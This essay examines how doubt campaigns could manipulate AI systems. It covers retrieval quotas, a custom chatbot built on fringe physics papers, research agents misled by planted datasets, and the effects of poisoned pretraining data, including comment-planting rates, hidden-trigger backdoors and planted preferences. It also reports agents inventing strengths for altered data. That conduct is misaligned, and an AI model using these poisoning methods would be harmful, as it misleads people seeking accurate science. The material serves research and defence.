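The minority reaches 40% only if the software finds two of the minority's documents. The software searches the top 20 results first and continues to the 50th if it needs more. If the ranking were unrelated to which side a document took, at least two of the minority's three documents would appear in the top 50 half the time. Exactly one would appear about 38% of the time, giving the minority one place in five. On average, the minority would supply about 28% of what the model read, still more than nine times its share of the collection.

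A campaign could raise that average by getting two pages into the top 50, which is much easier than outnumbering 97 documents. Further pages would help it little, because the quota also limits how many places each side can fill. The rule therefore stops one side of a contested question from crowding out the other by publishing more text, but it also gives a tiny minority on a settled question far more space than it would otherwise get.

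A developer who used the quota would first have to make a threshold judgment. Counting the retrieved documents is a poor way to make it, since a campaign can publish as many as it likes. It would be safer to judge by source quality and to tell the model roughly where most of the evidence lies. In 2026 OpenAI pointed NPR to a rule of this kind in its Model Spec, which calls for "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". With only five places, a side with 3% of the evidence would normally get none, but the answer could still mention that a few sources disagree.

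Developers could also create false balance by accident when they measure how well a model handles disagreement. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that checks each claim in an answer against each retrieved document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Answers with fewer conflicted claims score better, and an assistant can improve its score by acknowledging the disagreement.

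This has a good purpose. If an assistant says everyone should get vaccinated when some of its documents describe exceptions for people with severe allergies, it leaves out something important. When Liu and colleagues gave models feedback about such conflicts, the models answered a standard set of questions more truthfully.

But under the basic measure, a single contradicting document is enough to make a claim conflicted. One test question asks who wrote *Dreams from My Father*. Some of the passages supplied with it name Barack Obama, and others, which researchers altered, name Joe Biden. An assistant that simply gave the right answer would be making a conflicted claim. A second version of the measure accounts for how many documents are on each side, so a split of 97 to three would count as a conflict of only 0.03, but it still treats every document as equally reliable. If a developer rewarded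 models for good scores without first removing bad sources, a campaign might be able to make the models hedge by planting a single page. This is an inference from how the measure works, and Liu and colleagues did not test it.

### A chatbot built on fringe physics

A person who sets up a chatbot can also choose what it retrieves. For *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues made two customised versions of ChatGPT, one on gravitational waves and the other on the fine-structure constant, a number that describes the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive of mostly unorthodox science. They told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream research, and not to reveal where they came from.

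Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. When asked whether gravitational waves exist, ordinary ChatGPT described them as ripples in spacetime and scored 7 and 9. The customised version answered that they were real but were not ripples in spacetime, and scored 1 and 0. Another question was whether a deeper law could explain the fine-structure constant, which nobody yet knows. The customised version answered yes and scored 1 from both physicists, while ordinary ChatGPT scored 6 and 10. The wrong answers were fluent and detailed, and choosing the papers had taken only about ten hours for each subject.

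The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and written the questions, so the test was not blind, but the errors were large enough that this probably matters little. A more important limit is that the chatbots were following instructions. The demonstration shows what someone who controls a chatbot's settings can do, but not that ten fringe papers on the open web would have the same effect. Collins and colleagues think that ordinary chatbots mostly reflect mainstream science because most online material about technical subjects comes from mainstream sources.

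A company running a doubt campaign could hide its influence by offering the public a helpful-looking assistant on the safety of its product. Users would have no way of knowing which papers the assistant had been given or what instructions came with them. This is conjecture, but the tobacco companies' research committee also appeared to the public as a source of scientific advice.

### Planted datasets and provenance audits

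Researchers now use AI agents that search for data, analyse it and write up the results. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested whether an altered copy of a genuine dataset, placed in a public archive, could mislead these agents. They begin with the 1969 "doubt is our product" memo and argue that such a scheme would be cheaper than the old methods. A company would not need to pay a scientist or hide a ghostwriter, because honest researchers would produce the misleading results themselves. They describe this as a threat that nobody has yet observed in practice.

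They tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on five subjects, including discrimination in hiring and the safety of driverless cars. For each subject they made one altered dataset that contradicted the genuine finding and another that exaggerated it. They kept these in private archives that looked public to the agents, so that no false data reached the internet. The instructions to the agents never mentioned a dataset.

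The agents retrieved the altered data in 84% of 450 runs. They reported the false conclusion without any warning in 49.56% of runs and noticed the manipulation in only 6%. Contradicting the finding worked about as well as exaggerating it. Google's agent was misled most often (62% of runs), followed by Anthropic's (55%) and OpenAI's (31%).

In some runs, the agents found both versions of the data but criticised the genuine version's methods and accepted the altered one. They also credited the altered data with strengths that nobody had claimed for it, in one case describing it as part of a preregistered study. A company could cite an agent's report as independent support, much as the tobacco industry's 1954 booklet relied on sceptics with no connection to the industry.

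The 49.56% figure does not estimate how often this would happen to working scientists, because it depends on the altered dataset turning up in the agent's search. In practice, such a dataset would have to compete with every other dataset on the subject. People who run such agents may also check the results. But Gyevnár and colleagues found that asking the agent to be more critical did not help it recognise the altered data, although it made the false conclusion less common.

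In another 450 runs, they compared two defences with no defence. One was an instruction to the agent to behave like an honest, statistically careful scientist. The other added a provenance audit, a set of checks on where a dataset came from and whether it can be trusted. The agent looked for papers that cited the dataset and signs that other people used it, searched for statistical oddities, compared it with related datasets, and considered whether someone might have tampered with it.

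| | Told to act as a careful scientist | Same instruction plus provenance audit |
|---|---|---|
| Used the altered data | 80.7% | 40% |
| Noticed the manipulation | 30.67% | 77.33% |
| Reported the false conclusion without warning | 16.67% | 0% |

The audit worked very well, with no failures in 150 runs, but an audit that failed 2% of the time would still produce that result about 5% of the time (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05). The agents also used the altered data in 40% of runs. They avoided the worst outcome because they noticed the manipulation or added caveats, and someone who quoted only the main result could leave the caveats out.

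The most useful signs of tampering were disagreement with related datasets and simple statistical oddities, such as impossible values. A more careful forger might avoid the oddities, but disagreement with other data is harder to hide because the campaign needs its dataset to support a different conclusion. Comparing datasets could also help when the data is genuine but selectively chosen, because the comparison brings in some of what the campaign left out.

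Honest dissenters could fail the same checks. A new dataset has no papers citing it, and an important one may contradict everything before it. In 1965, an audit that automatically rejected unusual data would have rejected Clair Patterson's figures for natural lead. The agent would do better to report the disagreement, say how each set of measurements was made, and leave the decision to a person who can investigate.

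## Text planted in AI training data

A developer that finds a planted page in its chatbot's search results can block the site. Blocking doesn't help once a model has learned from the page in pretraining, because the developer cannot easily find and delete what one page contributed. The page could then influence answers even when the chatbot doesn't search. But models probably never learn from most planted text, and instruction tuning may weaken the effect of the text they do learn from.

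### From web page to training set

Developers get much of their pretraining text from crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Many use Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about 2 billion pages at a time. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's website would end up in a training set. They replaced real comments in archived pages with planted ones, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the cleaning software used to build Dolma 3, a public training set.

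| Stage | Share of pages that pass | Left from 100,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment is still there after software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes basic rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes checks for English | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The result is 0.13%, or about one crawled page in 750. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But a campaign would have to comment on every page that has comments to reach 0.13%, and nobody has reported a campaign on that scale.

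Even as a maximum, the figure is probably too high. It includes every page with comments, but in a separate count by Graf and colleagues, at most 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the estimate to about 0.03%. Some sites also have spam protection that isn't visible in archived pages. Commercial developers may use stricter or looser filters than Dolma 3's, so the figure could be quite different for ChatGPT or Gemini.

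The filters did little to separate planted text from ordinary text. Pages with planted comments passed all three filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider this difference significant. Because the filters evaluate whole pages, a planted paragraph on a good page usually passes with the rest of the page.

Online advertisements did not work as a way to plant text, because Graf and colleagues found no advertising text in any of the million or more advertising slots they examined in archived pages. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In a test, only about 1% of planted gibberish survived this rewriting, compared with 65% of planted claims that one company was better than another. Doubt campaigns write ordinary prose, so rewriting would offer only limited protection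 against them.

### A planted preference in small models

Graf and colleagues also trained five models on text containing planted statements to test their effect. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The planted statements favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna, and made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training text. After pretraining, the researchers instruction-tuned each model with no planted text.

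The researchers tested for a preference by comparing pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they praised and checking which one the model rated as more probable. Models trained without the planted text rated praise for the company it favoured as more probable a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that rate.

| Model size | 0.001% planted, before tuning | 0.001% planted, after tuning | 0.1% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, after tuning |
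|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the larger models were more sensitive to the smallest amount of planted text, but tuning removed more of the preference from them. At the highest amount, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. When the planted statements had no labels marking questions and answers, which made them most like an ordinary article or comment, none of the effect remained in the largest model.

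These results are reassuring, but the models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and the trend may not continue. Company preferences are also easy to influence, because the web contains no settled answer on whether Citroën is better than Renault, so the planted statements had little to contradict. A false claim about smoking would contradict a great deal of accurate text.

### What the 250-document study showed

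An earlier study seems to suggest that a campaign would need very little text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 100 planted documents were not enough to affect the models, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

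The documents taught the models a hidden trigger, a particular phrase that made them produce gibberish when it appeared in a prompt. The models otherwise behaved normally, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents can change what a model says about a subject such as vaccines, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the trigger would survive realistic instruction tuning and safety training. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different trigger.

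A trigger phrase may need so few documents because it appears nowhere else, so no other text trains the model to respond differently. A false claim has to compete with accurate pages on the same subject, and a bigger training set usually contains more of those. If that explanation is right, a campaign to change a belief would have to supply a certain share of the text rather than a fixed number of documents.

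This greatly affects how much effort a campaign needs. Graf and colleagues use the 250-document figure to estimate that a campaign might have to comment on only 100,000 to a million pages. For a changed preference, their lowest amount, 0.001% of the training data, is a better guide. They trained their largest model on about 52 billion tokens (word fragments), so 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of average length. If one page in 750 gets through, a campaign would have to comment on nearly 8 million pages. For FineWeb, a public collection of web text with more than 15 trillion tokens of English, the same share would take about 3 million surviving comments and more than 2 billion attempts, about as many pages as Common Crawl releases at a time. A campaign with its own websites would need fewer pages, because full articles contain more text than comments, but it would still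 need a great many.

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested something closer to a doubt campaign by putting false medical information into a widely used training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with vaccine misinformation, which took 2,000 articles, led to 4.8% more harmful content in the model's output. Graf and colleagues' lowest share of planted text was also 0.001%. Small amounts of false text can therefore have a measurable effect, and even a modest increase in harmful content matters when people are asking about their health. But an overall increase does not show that the model had learned to treat any particular claim as true.

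### Propaganda in Common Crawl

Some chatbots have cited the Pravda network's pages after searching the web, and the pages have also reached the Common Crawl archive. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by DFRLab, found that the archive held about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, could not test whether any model had learned from them because it used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, without instruction tuning, whose training data ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

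DFRLab tested whether Llama could reproduce older propaganda by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it continued the text word for word. Llama reproduced most of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. It had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from RRN, a site run by a Russian influence operation called Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them.

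DFRLab takes the RRN result as a sign that Meta's filters kept the pages out of the training data. That may be right, but models mostly memorise text that appears many times, so Llama could have learned from RRN without being able to recite it. The RT result is good evidence that the article was in the training data, but a model that can recite an article won't necessarily repeat its claims when a user asks about the subject.

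DFRLab also predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. Forty thousand pages are a tiny part of the archive, and developers may filter them out. The prediction is more plausible for obscure subjects and for languages with little other text.

Training data can become more one-sided without anybody planting text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) traced state media in the FineWeb collections, counting both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among English pages from these outlets, the government-controlled share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, or from 33% to 82% under older ratings of which outlets are controlled. The share has jumped since 2024 mainly because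 independent publishers blocked crawlers from copying their pages.

State media of both kinds made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so their overall effect in English is probably small. But they made up 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and more than half of those came from controlled outlets. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Waight and others in which further training on Chinese state media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

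Some developers filter such material out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses other views, such as gay rights. The developers argue that crawled text on these topics reflects legal pressure rather than what Russians think. This is a good reason for filtering, but the developer has to choose the topics, and a careless filter could also remove writing by the few dissenters who managed to publish.

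### A ghostwritten review of glyphosate

A company can get its text into training data just by publishing it in sources people already trust. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Its named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans.

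In an internal email from a lawsuit, made public in 2017, a Monsanto employee proposed saving money on a new paper by having the company write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee recalled handling the 2000 review that way, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

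Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes studied what happened to the review after publication and described their findings in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*. The review was among the most-cited 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate, and most papers that cited it did not mention its questionable origins. Health agencies in the United States and New Zealand cited it without caveats even after 2017. Several Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors kept it out. Those who wanted to keep the review as a source argued that it had passed peer review and that the journal had never retracted it. Wikipedia's rule of due weight relies on journals, so the mistake was hard to correct while the journal had not retracted the paper.

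Kaurov and Oreskes note that many AI models train on Wikipedia. Developers often design quality filters to favour text that resembles Wikipedia or educational writing, so the filters that remove most planted comments would probably let the review through. Monsanto's employees were writing for human readers, so the review was not planted text. No one appears to have measured whether it has changed any chatbot's answers.

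The journal retracted the review in late 2025, a few months after Kaurov and Oreskes complained. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's editors-in-chief, objected that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the review without being named as authors, and that its conclusions on cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies although other studies existed. According to the retraction notice, Monsanto might also have paid the authors without disclosure (Nestle, 2026). Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the acknowledgements had thanked the company's scientists for their contributions. A 2017 inquiry by Williams's medical college had found no evidence that he broke its rule against ghostwriting.

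In July 2026, 66 scientists and others called for the journal to reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue that the journal identified no scientific error. They say the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, that the review disclosed this gap, and that regulators who later saw all the data reached similar conclusions. The European Food Safety Authority had also said that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment. Borgert and colleagues call the retraction censorship and point out that a fund linked to lawsuits against industry paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research.

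Borgert and colleagues are right that a retraction over authorship doesn't prove the conclusions wrong. Whether glyphosate causes cancer is still disputed: the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but several regulators disagree. However, some of the support that Borgert and colleagues cite is less independent than it sounds. Williams was lead author on one later review, and Helmut Greim, lead author on another, also signed the editorial. Ten of the 66 signatories declared interests related to glyphosate.

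Even if the review was right about glyphosate, the company's role in writing it was hidden from its readers and from any model trained on it. The EPA said its next assessment would not rely on the review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). An agency can drop a source, but a retraction doesn't change models already trained on the review. The hundreds of papers that cite it will also remain available for training new models.

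### Planting a belief and planting a dispute

A campaign might want a model to state a falsehood, such as that smoking is harmless, or just to describe a settled question as disputed. The strategy in the 1969 tobacco memo had the second aim, but for human readers. Most research on planted training text has tested triggers, preferences or false statements, so it is more relevant to the first aim.

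In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) give some reason to think that the two aims need different text. They continued pretraining four small models on statements about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France, and varied how many of the statements were false.

When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The share of ambiguous answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35% throughout. Even an equal mixture of true and false statements mostly moved the models from the right answer to the wrong one, without making them noticeably more hesitant.

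A campaign that wanted a model to hedge might therefore do better to plant text about disagreement than outright falsehoods. The experiment can't confirm this, because Churina and colleagues counted any answer that matched neither the true nor the false option as ambiguous, whether or not it said that experts disagree.

Planting a dispute might also take less text, because there is often less to compete with. Imagine that 10,000 pages say a chemical causes cancer, but only 200 of them mention how many scientists agree. A campaign that published 200 pages calling the chemical safe would supply about 2% of the text on whether it is dangerous:

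200 / (10,000 + 200) ≈ 2%

If the same 200 pages said that scientists were divided, they would supply half of the text on what scientists think:

200 / (200 + 200) = 50%

The second campaign faces less opposition, though page counts alone don't determine what a model learns. Its message is also harder to filter out, because the claim that some scientists disagree is nearly always true.

If planted text led a model to treat a question as disputed, the assistant's norm of balance could cause it to supply the opposing arguments itself. Instruction tuning weakened the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, but it could strengthen a planted dispute if it trained the model to give both sides. Both possibilities are conjecture.

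The three small models that Cheon tested on climate change, vaccines and evolution showed almost no false balance in their answers to single questions, even though people have published doubts about these subjects on the web for decades and ordinary training data presumably contains many of them. So much has been written about the scientific consensus on each subject that a few hundred planted pages would probably make little difference. A new chemical that few people have written about would be an easier target.

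### An experiment that could settle it

There does not seem to be a published experiment that plants a dispute in training data and compares it with planting a falsehood. Researchers could run one safely by inventing a chemical and writing all the literature about it. For example, they could write 1,000 documents, of which 970 accept that the chemical damages the kidneys, and keep them in a private training set. They would then train several copies of the same model, adding different text to each:

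- nothing
- documents claiming that the chemical is harmless
- documents claiming that scientists are divided, without taking a side
- neutral documents about the chemical, to check whether extra attention alone has an effect

They would repeat this with different numbers of added documents and different amounts of unrelated text. If the number of documents needed stayed the same as the training set grew, planted disputes would work like the hidden triggers. If it grew in proportion, a campaign would find it much harder to influence the largest models.

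The researchers would then instruction-tune two copies of each model, one with examples that teach it to give both sides of disputed questions and one without. They would ask each copy whether the chemical is harmful and how far scientists agree, and score errors separately from false balance, as Cheon did. They should also ask about an open question and a settled one, neither of which the planted text had covered. If a model hedged on every subject, they could not attribute its hedging about the chemical to the planted text.

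The main result would be the smallest number of documents that changed the model's answers. If 50 documents describing a divided profession produced two-sided answers, but it took 500 false ones to make the model call the chemical harmless, planting a dispute would be easier than planting a false conclusion. If the two-sided answers appeared only after the tuning that taught balance, the balance norm would be the weak point, and developers could correct the problem by adding examples of settled questions. The planted dispute might also fade during tuning, as the company preferences did.

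The researchers would need to train each version several times, because a single training run can give an unusual result. This is affordable at a small scale, since Graf and colleagues' largest model took about nine hours to train on four servers. Repeating the experiment at the size of a commercial model would cost far more, and probably only a few large developers could do it.
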